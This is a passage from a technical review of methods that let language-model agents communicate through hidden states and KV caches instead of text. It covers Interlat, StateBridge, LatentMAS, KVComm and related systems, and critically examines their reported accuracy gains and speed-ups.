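$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_S\,\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_A\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$$

The task loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. A receiver could reduce it by learning the tasks and ignoring the message, so the separation loss rewards the receiver for predicting differently when the message changes:

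$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=-\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid H),\,p(\cdot\mid \tilde H)\big)$$

Here *H* is the correct message, $\tilde H$ is the message for another task in the same training batch, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the receiver chooses between "sofa" and "table". If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the correct message, and 0.1 and 0.9 with the other one, the divergence is 0.37.

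The receiver could also increase this divergence by predicting odd words whenever it gets the correct message. The alignment loss discourages this by keeping the predictions close to those a model makes when it reads the same plan as text.

Training also mixes hidden states with token embeddings. For each example, the software draws a rate *r* from 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. It keeps the hidden states for the first fraction *r* of the plan and uses embeddings for the rest. With a 20-token plan and *r* = 0.3, the receiver gets six hidden states followed by 14 embeddings.

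The main test is ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The receiver gets a task, such as putting two newspapers in an armchair, and has 20 steps to finish it. It issues commands like "go to sofa 1" and reads what it finds there. Du and colleagues trained on 3,119 tasks and tested on 140 in familiar rooms ("seen") and 134 in new ones ("unseen"). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

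| What the receiver gets | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the plan | 70.5 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| The plan as text, same receiver | 64.3 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| No message, same receiver | 62.1 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| The plan as text, receiver trained on text plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| No plan, receiver trained without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 | 57.1 | 50.3 |
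| Hidden states of another task's plan | 61.4 | 61.9 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Random vectors with the message's mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 | 44.5 | 34.3 |

The fairest text baseline is the receiver trained on text plans. The 7B model completes about five more of the 140 seen tasks than this baseline, and less than one more of the 134 unseen tasks. The 0.5B model completes about five more seen tasks and about nine more unseen tasks.

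In a mismatched-message control, the 7B receiver gets the plan for a different task and performs about as well as it does with no message. With the correct plan, it does 9.0 points better on seen tasks and 3.5 points better on unseen ones, so it does use some of the content. But it may not need much detail. On unseen tasks, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real message come within half a point of its score, even though they don't preserve the order of the plan.

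The 0.5B results are harder to interpret. With white noise, the model scored 57.2% on unseen tasks, almost the same as with the real message. Du and colleagues describe this noise both as a disturbance of the message and as a random sample of the same length. If the noise replaced the message, the plan contributed almost nothing to the small model's gain on unseen tasks.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat did slightly worse than text-based training on the easier problems and better on the hardest level.

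### Compression and the 24-fold speed-up

In a second stage, Du and colleagues freeze the receiver and adapter and train the sender to produce shorter messages. Instead of writing text, the sender passes its last hidden state through a small bridge network, uses the result as its next input, and repeats this until it has produced a fixed number of vectors.

This training again combines three losses. The first is the receiver's error on the task. The second measures how much the receiver's predictions differ between the short message and the full one, giving more weight to tokens where the full message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If the receiver's uncertainty about a token falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when it gets the full message, the token's weight is proportional to 1.5. If the uncertainty doesn't fall, the weight is zero. The third loss keeps the average direction of the short message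 close to that of the full one.

| Message to the 7B receiver | Time to produce it | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, about 440 vectors | 9.19 s | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| 128 vectors, trained sender | 2.25 s | 68.1 | 62.9 |
| 8 vectors, trained sender | 0.20 s | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| 8 vectors, untrained sender | 0.39 s | 64.0 | 57.5 |
| None | – | 62.1 | 62.2 |

The "up to 24×" in the paper's abstract is 9.19 seconds divided by 0.39. It compares a full-length latent message with one that the software cuts off after eight vectors, and it counts only the sender's time to produce the message. It leaves out the receiver's 20 steps, so a whole task speeds up by much less. The 0.39 seconds come from the untrained sender, although the abstract attributes the speedup to learned compression. On unseen tasks, the receiver does worse with the untrained sender's message than with no message. The trained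 sender is faster, producing its message about 46 times as fast as the full-length one.

Compression removes most of the benefit on unseen tasks. Of the compressed messages, only the 128-vector one does better than sending no message, by about one task out of 134. Llama-3.1-8B kept more of the benefit, with a success rate on unseen tasks of 70.9% with full messages, 64.9% with eight trained vectors and 58.4% with no message.

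### StateBridge: a rotation in place of training

StateBridge, a method by Peng and colleagues, requires no training and works between copies of one model. It discards the sender's private reasoning and keeps the hidden states of the last 64 tokens of the sender's message. These form a matrix *S* with one row per token. Looking up the same tokens in the embedding table gives a matrix *R* of the same shape. *R* is the input the receiver would get if the message were sent as text, so it serves as a target for converting *S*.

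The central step is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings one set of points as close as possible to another:

$$\min_Q \lVert SQ-R\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q=I$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Expanding it gives

$$\lVert SQ-R\rVert_F^2=\lVert S\rVert_F^2+\lVert R\rVert_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top S^\top R)$$

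because *Q* leaves the length of every row unchanged. Only the last term depends on *Q*, so the task is to maximize the trace. The singular value decomposition writes $S^\top R$ as $UDV^\top$, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *D* is diagonal with entries $d_i\ge 0$. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top UDV^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(ZD)=\sum_i Z_{ii}\,d_i,\qquad Z=V^\top Q^\top U$$

*Z* is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when *Z* is the identity matrix, which gives $Q=UV^\top$.

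Take a message of two tokens with hidden states (10, 0) and (6, 8) and embeddings (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then

$$S^\top R=\begin{pmatrix}-6&10\\-8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=UV^\top=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the hidden states by *Q* gives (−3.16, 9.49) and (−9.49, 3.16). The hidden states are 53° apart, while the embeddings are 90° apart. A rotation can't change the angle between two vectors, so each rotated hidden state is about 18° from its target embedding.

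The vectors are still ten times too long. Norm calibration rescales each one to the average length of the embeddings in the vocabulary, which is 1 in this example, and gives (−0.32, 0.95) and (−0.95, 0.32). Vocabulary anchoring then moves each vector toward the embedding nearest to it in direction:

$$\bar s=(1-\alpha)\,\hat s+\alpha\,e_{\text{nearest}}$$

With α = 0.3, the value in the paper, the receiver gets (−0.22, 0.96) and (−0.96, 0.22).

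The full method adds a step that may defeat its purpose. Before computing the rotation, it centers both sets of points and whitens them, rescaling each set so that it varies equally in all the directions it occupies. Afterwards, it restores the spread and mean of *R*. In the two-token example, centering turns each pair into two opposite vectors, and whitening gives all four vectors the same length. The rotation then fits perfectly, and the result is (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the embeddings of the text.

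The same thing happens to 64 distinct tokens in a space of 2,560 dimensions. After centering and whitening, the dot products between tokens are almost the same in both sets, whatever the hidden states were:

$$S_wS_w^\top\approx KI-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\approx R_wR_w^\top$$

Here *K* is the number of tokens and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. A rotation can therefore map one set onto the other, and the receiver gets roughly the embeddings of the last 64 tokens. Repeated tokens and a small regularization constant cause some deviation. By these formulas, using StateBridge is similar to sending a short piece of text.

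Peng and colleagues prove that ridge regression, a regularized linear fit, also returns the token embeddings when its regularization is weak. Yet in the paper's ablation, replacing the rotation with ridge regression lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 82.4% to 74.9%. Two nearly identical prefixes should not produce scores 7.5 points apart, so the software may compute the map differently from the formulas, for instance over a batch of messages. Sending the 64 plain embeddings would settle the question, but the ablations don't include that test.

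Peng and colleagues ran the evaluation with their chain of planner, critic, refiner and judge. The table gives average scores in percent over five benchmarks for the first two models and eight for the others. The KV-cache column shows results for LatentMAS, which passes the sender's cache to the receiver.

| Model | Single model | Text | KV cache | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
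| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |

StateBridge beats text on 21 of the 26 combinations of model and benchmark, ties on two and loses on three. Its largest leads are on hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 52.5% with StateBridge and 43.4% with text. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, StateBridge's ten-point lead over text amounts to three problems.

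Some of the smaller leads may be noise. When Peng and colleagues varied α on the programming benchmark MBPP+, Qwen3-4B scored 73.3% at 0.1, 69.3% at 0.2, 75.9% at 0.3 and 72.2% at 0.4, with no obvious reason for the jumps. Text scored 69.8%.

In one case study, a critic restated the planner's diagnosis from a 16-vector prefix and used the word "koilonychia", which was not among the last 16 tokens. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix carries more information than the text. But the critic's standard prompt also contains the medical question. If the case study used that prompt, the critic could have worked out the term from the patient's symptoms.

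*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran StateBridge with two agents as a baseline for its own method, which sends probability-weighted embeddings together with cues from a middle layer. With Qwen3-8B, StateBridge scored higher than the new method on GPQA-Diamond (52.5% to 49.5%), but lower on the MATH500 problem set (93.2% to 95.2%) and on AIME (68.3% to 75.0%). StateBridge beat CIPHER on all three. The comparison has no text baseline for these agent pairs, so the evidence that StateBridge outperforms text still comes from the original paper.

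### Latent-Lens: a receiver that cannot see the image

In all of these tests, the receiver sees the same problem as the sender and could in principle work out the message itself. *Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) tests a case where it can't. The sender, SmolVLM-256M, reads an image and a question about it. The receiver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the question and has to answer it without seeing the image.

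The prefix is only three vectors long, all computed from the sender's last token. The software takes that token's hidden state from each of the sender's 30 layers and averages the states in groups of ten, which gives vectors of 576 numbers. A small two-layer network converts each vector to the receiver's width of 896. The receiver's original weights stay frozen, but training adds LoRA, small low-rank corrections to its query and value matrices. The 1.6 million trainable parameters are about 0.2% of the two models' combined size.

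The table shows accuracy in percent on CLEVR, which asks about shapes in computer-generated scenes, and GQA, which asks about photographs. For conditions that Shahdloo and colleagues ran three times, it gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Method | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model answers alone | 58.6 | 41.8 |
| Receiver with LoRA, no image | 42.4 ± 0.2 | 46.2 ± 1.3 |
| Text message, receiver with LoRA | 58.3 ± 5.7 | 61.8 ± 1.0 |
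| Text message describing the evidence, receiver with LoRA | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| Latent-Lens | 81.0 ± 7.9 | 65.4 ± 5.4 |

The receiver learns to guess surprisingly well without the image, scoring 42.4% on CLEVR, so that is the proper baseline. Latent-Lens adds almost 39 points there and 19 on GQA, which is good evidence that information about the image gets through. However, Shahdloo and colleagues did not test messages made from the wrong image. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* found the same benefit for relayed caches across five models when only the sender had the information.

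Latent-Lens's advantage over text depends on what the sender writes. The standard text baseline asks the vision model for a single word or short phrase, and the model's messages average about one word, so the receiver may get only "7" when the scene contains eight objects. Asking instead for one or two sentences of visual evidence halves Latent-Lens's lead on CLEVR, from about 23 points to 11.5. On GQA, its lead over the better text baseline is 3.6 points, less than its own standard deviation.

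The prefix may also contain information about the answer more than about the image. The vision model has processed the question, and a simple classifier can predict the correct CLEVR answer from the average of the last ten layers in 70.1% of cases.

Latent-Lens took 781 milliseconds per answer, compared with 2,137 for text, of which 1,523 were spent writing a 50-token description. The accuracy test used one-word text messages instead, so the paper's speedup and its main accuracy gains are measured against different text baselines.

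### How failures show in the results

A wrong conversion can push accuracy far below what the receiver scores with no message. Without its adapter, the 7B Interlat receiver still wrote fluent text but finished 4.1% of seen tasks and 4.5% of unseen ones. Replacing StateBridge's prefix with random noise lowered Qwen3-4B's average to 48.8%, compared with 71.6% for a single model. Doing better than noise is therefore a weak test of a message, because noise harms the receiver.

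Errors in vector length alone seem to do less harm, but the evidence is indirect. Removing norm calibration from StateBridge lowered the average from 82.4% to 79.5%. The whitening steps remove the 140-fold difference before calibration, so this ablation tests only a fine adjustment.

An overfitted adapter works on material like its training data but fails on new material. Compared with sending no message, eight-vector messages from Interlat's trained sender raise success by 4.3 points on seen tasks but lower it by 1.7 points on unseen ones. Latent-Lens may show the same problem when its LoRA has more capacity. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 cut GQA accuracy from 71.6% to 57.1%, but accuracy was 70.0% at rank 64, so random variation between training runs could explain much of the drop.

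A receiver that ignores its prefix is harder to notice because its answers look normal. When Du and colleagues removed the separation loss, success fell to 58.8% on seen tasks and 60.7% on unseen ones, near the 62% that the full version reaches with no message. Even with that loss, the receiver barely distinguished correct messages from mismatched ones for about the first 2,000 training steps, then learned to do so quite suddenly.

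A system can score well despite this failure. Peng and colleagues' four-agent chain scored 84.5% on GSM8K when its messages were random noise, compared with 82.4% for a single model. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found a similar effect when they tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Messages made from other problems produced 8.3 points of a 15-point gain.

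## Passing the KV cache between copies of one model

A receiver that gets a soft prefix still has to run prefill over it to compute keys and values. If the sender is a copy of the same model, its KV cache already contains them. The simplest cache transfer therefore puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own at every layer *l*:

$$K_r^{\,l}\leftarrow[K_s^{\,l};K_r^{\,l}],\qquad V_r^{\,l}\leftarrow[V_s^{\,l};V_r^{\,l}]$$

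If the sender has read "Alice is in Athens" as four tokens and the receiver then reads a question about Alice, every token of the question attends, at each layer, to the sender's four cache entries and to the question up to that point. The rest of the receiver's computation stays the same.

If the transfer covers all layers and the positions are correct, the receiver computes what it would have computed after processing the sender's text followed by its own. Transferring the full cache for ordinary text therefore saves the receiver from processing that text, but gives it no more information than the text would.

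The KV cache is also a large message. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with eight key-value heads, and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values together take up 147,456 bytes per token, or about 150 megabytes for 1,000 tokens.

### Keeping positions consistent

Rotary encoding treats a query or key as a series of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with a query at position *t*, a key at position *i* and a rotation of ω per position, the score is

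$$(R_{\omega t}\,q)^\top(R_{\omega i}\,k)=q^\top R_{\omega(i-t)}\,k$$

*LoopGuard* (2026) points out that the positions of a key and a query affect their attention score only through the distance between them. Suppose each position adds a rotation of ω = 30°, and the key of "Athens" and the query of the receiver's first token are both (1, 0) before rotation. "Athens" is at position 3. If the receiver numbers its first token 4, the distance is one position and the score is cos 30°, or 0.87. If it numbers that token 0, the key appears to be three positions ahead of the query, and the score is cos 90°, or 0.

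The easiest remedy is to start numbering the receiver's tokens after the sender's last token. Shi and colleagues do this, and so does *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which sends the cache of a single layer.

The software can also move the keys. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) undoes the rotation for the old position *p* and applies the one for the new position *p′*:

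$$K'=R_{p'}R_p^{-1}K,\qquad V'=V$$

Values are not rotated, so they need no adjustment. In an example from *KVBoost* (2026), a key cached at position 50 must be rotated by a further 1,000 positions before the model can reuse it at position 1,050. Another option, in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026), is to store the keys unrotated and rotate them on reuse.

This corrects only the positions. If two senders process separate documents, the second document's entries are still computed without the first document in context. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse* therefore also recomputes the entries for some tokens, so that the entries for later text can reflect earlier text.

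### LatentMAS: a chain of agents that don't write

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., ICML 2026) introduces LatentMAS, a system that combines cache transfer with reasoning in hidden states. It needs no training, and all its agents are the same model with different prompts.

An agent first reads its prompt. The software then takes the last-layer hidden state at the final token, converts it, and feeds it back as the next input. After *m* of these latent steps, the cache contains *m* extra entries per layer, and the agent has not written any text. The steps involve no sampling, so the same input always produces the same latent steps.

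The conversion multiplies the hidden state by a realignment matrix $W_a$. The model's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, has one row per vocabulary word, and so does its embedding table, $W_{\text{in}}$. The matrix should turn each output row into the embedding of the same word:

$$\min_{W_a}\lVert\beta W_{\text{out}}W_a-W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F^2$$

where β accounts for the greater length of hidden states. Setting the derivative to zero and adding a small λ for numerical stability gives

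$$W_a=\tfrac1\beta\,(W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}+\lambda I)^{-1}W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{in}}$$

Let the output rows for "nine" and "six" be (2, 0) and (0, 1), their embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and β = 1. The solution with λ = 0 is the matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). It maps the state (1, 0.5), halfway between the two output rows, to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two embeddings. The fit is exact because there are only two words in two dimensions. A real vocabulary has far more words than dimensions, so the matrix fits them only approximately.

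Some models, including Qwen3-4B, use the same matrix for input and output. In these models, $W_a$ is almost exactly a multiple of the identity, so it changes the hidden state's length but barely changes its direction. Zou and colleagues report that realignment raises accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks.

In the main arrangement, a planner passes its cache to a critic. The critic reads its own prompt, takes its own latent steps and passes on the longer cache. A refiner does the same, and a solver then writes the answer. In a second, hierarchical arrangement, experts in mathematics, science and code work on the question and a summarizer writes the answer.

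Most of the cache positions the agents pass on come from their prompts. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026) ran the chain on Qwen3-4B with ten latent steps per agent and counted 1,023 transferred positions per problem on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Even if that count adds up all three handoffs, only 60 positions, about 6%, come from latent steps. The rest hold the agents' instructions and repeated copies of the question. One variant in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) drops these prompts from the message.

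### What the theorems prove

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless. Their information-preservation theorem is that an agent gives the same output whether it receives the preceding agents' cache or their outputs directly. The proof goes layer by layer. The same model computes the same keys and values from the same inputs, so recomputing them is equivalent to reading them from memory. If one layer's output is identical in both cases, the next layer's is too.

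The theorem assumes identical weights, the same inputs in the same order, and consistent positions. "Outputs" must mean the latent vectors themselves, since feeding in text sampled from them would give a different cache. The theorem therefore compares a cache with its own recomputation, and any ordinary prefix cache satisfies it. It does not show whether latent messages are better than written ones, or whether the receiver benefits from the content. Audits such as *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* test the latter by swapping in the cache of another problem.

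A separate theorem puts one latent step at about 236 tokens of text for Qwen3-4B and 471 for Qwen3-14B. It assumes that a hidden state is a sum of *d* independent meanings, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, which allows $3^d$ different states. Writing any sequence of *m* such states as text would then take at least

$$\frac{d\,m\,\log 3}{\log |V|}$$

tokens. Like the raw bit counts for hidden states, this counts the states that could exist, while a given prompt produces only one sequence of them. The paper's complexity theorem builds on this count, so its advantage over text depends on the same assumption.

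### LatentMAS against text

The table compares the accuracy of the four-agent chain when its agents communicate in text and when they use LatentMAS. Each accuracy cell gives the percentage for text first, then for LatentMAS. The last two columns give the range across model sizes.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Fewer output tokens | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.4 / 98.6 | 99.1 / 98.8 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 76–87% | 2.1–5.6× |
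| ARC-Challenge | 90.0 / 92.3 | 94.6 / 94.4 | 95.9 / 95.6 | 73–86% | 2.9–6.1× |
| GSM8K | 89.8 / 88.2 | 92.3 / 93.8 | 93.8 / 95.2 | 63–81% | 1.9–5.3× |
| MedQA | 65.3 / 66.3 | 75.0 / 75.3 | 80.3 / 80.7 | 47–64% | 2.1–2.9× |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.8 / 73.5 | 69.5 / 74.6 | 72.8 / 75.7 | 67–70% | 2.8–3.7× |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 79.7 / 79.9 | 80.5 / 80.5 | 81.1 / 86.5 | 59–70% | 3.0–3.3× |
| AIME 2024 | – | 53.3 / 56.7 | 63.3 / 66.7 | 67–77% | 4.0–4.1× |
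| AIME 2025 | – | 53.3 / 53.3 | 60.0 / 63.3 | 74–81% | 3.5–3.8× |
| GPQA-Diamond | – | 43.4 / 45.5 | 51.5 / 52.0 | 57–75% | 6.6–6.8× |

LatentMAS wins 45 of the 60 comparisons, ties six and loses nine, counting those with the hierarchical arrangement and two Llama models. Eight of the losses are on the two ARC sets and GSM8K, and none exceeds 1.6 points.

The wins are mostly small too. The paper reports average gains over text of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the hierarchy, but the Qwen results in its tables give average gains of only 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, or 2.3% and 1.3% in relative terms. The clearest gain is on code, at 2.9 to 5.1 points on MBPP+ in the chain. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The paper states that the AIME scores are averages of three runs, but every score equals a whole number of problems, which would be unlikely for such averages.

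The "up to 14.6% higher accuracy" in the abstract is the average gain over a single model. In percentage points, the chain's average gain is 7.7, and text agents achieve most of that gain too. Length limits may also have lowered the single model's accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B wrote 1,136 tokens on average with a limit of 2,048, so the limit probably cut off some answers.

LatentMAS's savings over text are much larger than its accuracy gains. Output-token counts leave out latent steps, but there are at most 240 of these per problem (three agents with up to 80 steps each). If all 240 are added to Qwen3-4B's 607 tokens on GSM8K, the total is still 73% below the text chain's 3,172 tokens. However, the LatentMAS chain takes longer than a single model in 21 of 24 cases.

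### The 128-token ablation

To find out where the gains come from, Zou and colleagues replaced either the latent reasoning or the latent communication with text. The table also includes the single model and the full text chain from their main results. All results use Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Message | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | None | 81.1 | 64.8 | 53.0 |
| Latent | Last 128 tokens of text | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
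| Text | KV cache | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Text | Full text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Latent | KV cache | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

LatentMAS scores 8 to 9 points higher than a variant that reasons in latent space but sends messages as text. But that variant sends only the last 128 tokens, while each agent in the full text chain writes over 1,000 tokens on average on MedQA. The full text chain, which also reasons in text, comes within 0.3 points of LatentMAS on MedQA and 1.5 on GSM8K, so truncation could explain most of the variant's lower score on those two benchmarks.

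The two rows that use text reasoning allow a fairer test of the channel. Sending the text scores 1.5 to 3.8 points higher than sending the cache on all three benchmarks, possibly because the cache also includes the previous agents' instructions, which the receiver may treat as its own. In these results, cache transfer alone doesn't improve accuracy, and any gain depends on combining it with latent steps.

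Zou and colleagues also tried to read the latent steps with a "debug mode", in which each agent writes a parallel text from the same context. On 100 GSM8K problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases with a correct final answer, and wrong in 18 of the other 20. This agreement is weaker evidence of communication than it seems, because every agent reads the question and a confusing question can mislead all of them. In one problem, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and the same sentence then gives the price of a red car. The critic, the refiner and the solver all added the car's price to the doll's. The error could have spread through the cache, or the same model could have misread the same sentence three times.

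### KVComm: choosing which layers to send

In KVComm, by Shi and colleagues, the sender reads a document and the receiver reads only the question, so the receiver needs the sender's message. The sender runs prefill once, generates no text, and sends the KV cache from some of its layers. KVCOMM, in capitals, is a different system by Ye and colleagues for reusing caches of text that the agents share.

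To choose the layers, KVComm measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the document. If layer *l* has *H* heads and the question has *n* tokens, the layer's score is

$$s_l=\frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{h,\,q,\,c}a^{\,l}_{hqc}$$

where $a^{\,l}_{hqc}$ is the attention weight from question token *q* to document token *c* in head *h*.

The software rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1 across layers, then mixes in a preference for the middle of the network:

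$$S^l=\alpha S_a^l+(1-\alpha)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $S_a^l$ is the rescaled score, μ is the middle layer and σ is 10. For Qwen and Falcon models, α is 0.8. A middle layer with an attention score of 0.60 gets 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. A layer ten places away with an attention score of 0.75 gets 0.72, so it ranks higher. For Llama models, α is 1, so the preference for middle layers has no effect. One example is enough to choose the layers for a whole dataset.

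Shi and colleagues tested nine pairs of models, four of identical models and five of different fine-tuned versions. The table shows the word-overlap scores for two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. "Full text" means the receiver reads the document itself.

| Task | No message | Text message | 30% of layers | 50% | 70% | Random 70% | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
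| Tip Sheets | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| QASPER | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| MuSiQue | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 2WikiMQA | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| TMATH | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

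Information clearly gets through. TMATH, which supplies hints for math problems, is the exception, but reading the hints in full doesn't help there either.

KVComm beats text messages, but the sender of a text message has to summarize the document in at most 256 tokens without knowing the question, so it can easily leave out what the receiver needs. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens improved the text scores only marginally on three datasets. Forwarding the document itself is a stronger text baseline and beats KVComm in most rows.

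Passing a random 70% of the layers works better than passing the 70% that KVComm selects on four of the eight tasks. Selection matters more when fewer layers are passed, and how much it matters also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B at 70%, selected layers score 0.72 on HotpotQA and random ones 0.28. At 30%, even the selected layers score 0.06, which is below the 0.19 scored with no message, so a partial cache can evidently disrupt the receiver.

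One ablation is hard to reconcile with the rotary formula. KVComm numbers the receiver's token positions from the end of the document at every layer, including layers that receive no cache. Shi and colleagues tried starting from 0 in those layers. Only the receiver's own tokens interact there, so shifting all their positions by the same amount should change nothing beyond rounding. Yet with two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the score on Countries fell from 0.46 to 0.26 when 30% of the layers received the cache, while other scores rose. The code probably changed something besides the starting position.

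The claim that KVComm needs up to six times less computation than reading the full text (the reported range is 2.5 to 6) is plausible only if it leaves out the sender's reading of the document. According to the paper's own complexity formula, both methods do the same work to process the document, because the sender has to read it, and they differ only in how the question and answer attend to it. Leaving out the sender's reading is reasonable when the sender has read the document anyway.

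### Models of different sizes with caches of the same shape

Two models can have different widths and still produce caches of the same shape. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B do, and so do Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used these pairs to mix caches without training. Both models read the same prompt, and the software averages their caches entry by entry at each layer:

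$$(K,V)_{\text{fused}}=\theta\,(K,V)_{\text{sender}}+(1-\theta)\,(K,V)_{\text{receiver}}$$

At θ = 1, the sender's cache replaces the receiver's. Cache-to-Cache trains a network for each pair of models to learn how to mix the two caches.

The table gives accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice benchmarks. "Best mix" uses the value of θ with the highest test score.

| System | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU-Redux | MMLU-Pro |
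|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B alone | 87.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 41.1 |
| 8B alone | 91.2 | 85.0 | 73.9 | 44.4 |
| 8B to 4B, replacement | 83.5 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 27.8 |
| 8B to 4B, best mix | 91.7 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 45.3 |
| 8B to 4B, text hint | 90.2 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 43.9 |
| 4B to 8B, replacement | 39.2 | 54.6 | 35.6 | 12.8 |
| 4B to 8B, best mix | 91.7 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 44.8 |
| 4B to 8B, text hint | 92.0 | 87.8 | 75.6 | 46.9 |

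Surprisingly, the 4B model can answer from the 8B model's cache. Matching shapes don't explain this, because replacement works far worse in the other direction and falls to chance level for the two smaller models.

The 4B model's lead over the 8B model comes from choosing θ on the test questions. When Khare instead chose θ on 1,000 training questions per benchmark, the scores were 91.2% on ARC-Challenge, level with the 8B model, and 84.4% on OpenBookQA, slightly below it. Both are still well above the scores of the 4B model alone.

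In this test, the 8B model has to read the prompt anyway and the score depends only on the next token, so the 8B model could have given its own answer with no extra computation. Mixing would be more useful if the smaller model then had to write a long answer. Khare also didn't compare mixing with averaging the two models' output probabilities, a simpler way to combine them. When the 4B model is the sender, a one-sentence text hint scores higher than mixing on all four benchmarks.

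The reported 12.2-fold speed-up is for the time to the first token of the answer, which is 121 milliseconds when passing the KV cache and 1,469 milliseconds when passing text. A complete 64-token answer takes 2.56 seconds with the cache and 3.92 seconds with text, a 1.5-fold speed-up.

### Models that keep a recurrent state

In Qwen3.5, three out of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which have no KV cache. Each keeps a matrix of fixed size, which it updates with every token, and the last few inputs for a short convolution. The software can't place the sender's matrix in front of the receiver's, as it can with a KV cache, so the receiver has to start from the sender's matrix instead of an empty one and then read its own prompt.

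HyLaMAS, by Liao and colleagues, extends LatentMAS in this way. It transfers the KV cache of the attention layers and the recurrent and convolution states of the other layers. The chain has the same four roles, and each of the first three agents runs 40 latent steps. Each cell shows the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly by a single model, the text chain and HyLaMAS.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
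|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96 / 91 / 94 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 / 99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87 / 81 / 81 | 94 / 92 / 91 | 94 / 95 / 93 |
| GSM8K | 73 / 67 / 80 | 92 / 85 / 93 | 96 / 90 / 97 |
| MedQA | 61 / 61 / 63 | 80 / 81 / 77 | 89 / 88 / 88 |
| MBPP+ | 42 / 49 / 49 | 73 / 75 / 73 | 85 / 79 / 76 |
| HumanEval+ | 50 / 52 / 58 | 70 / 77 / 87 | 83 / 93 / 90 |

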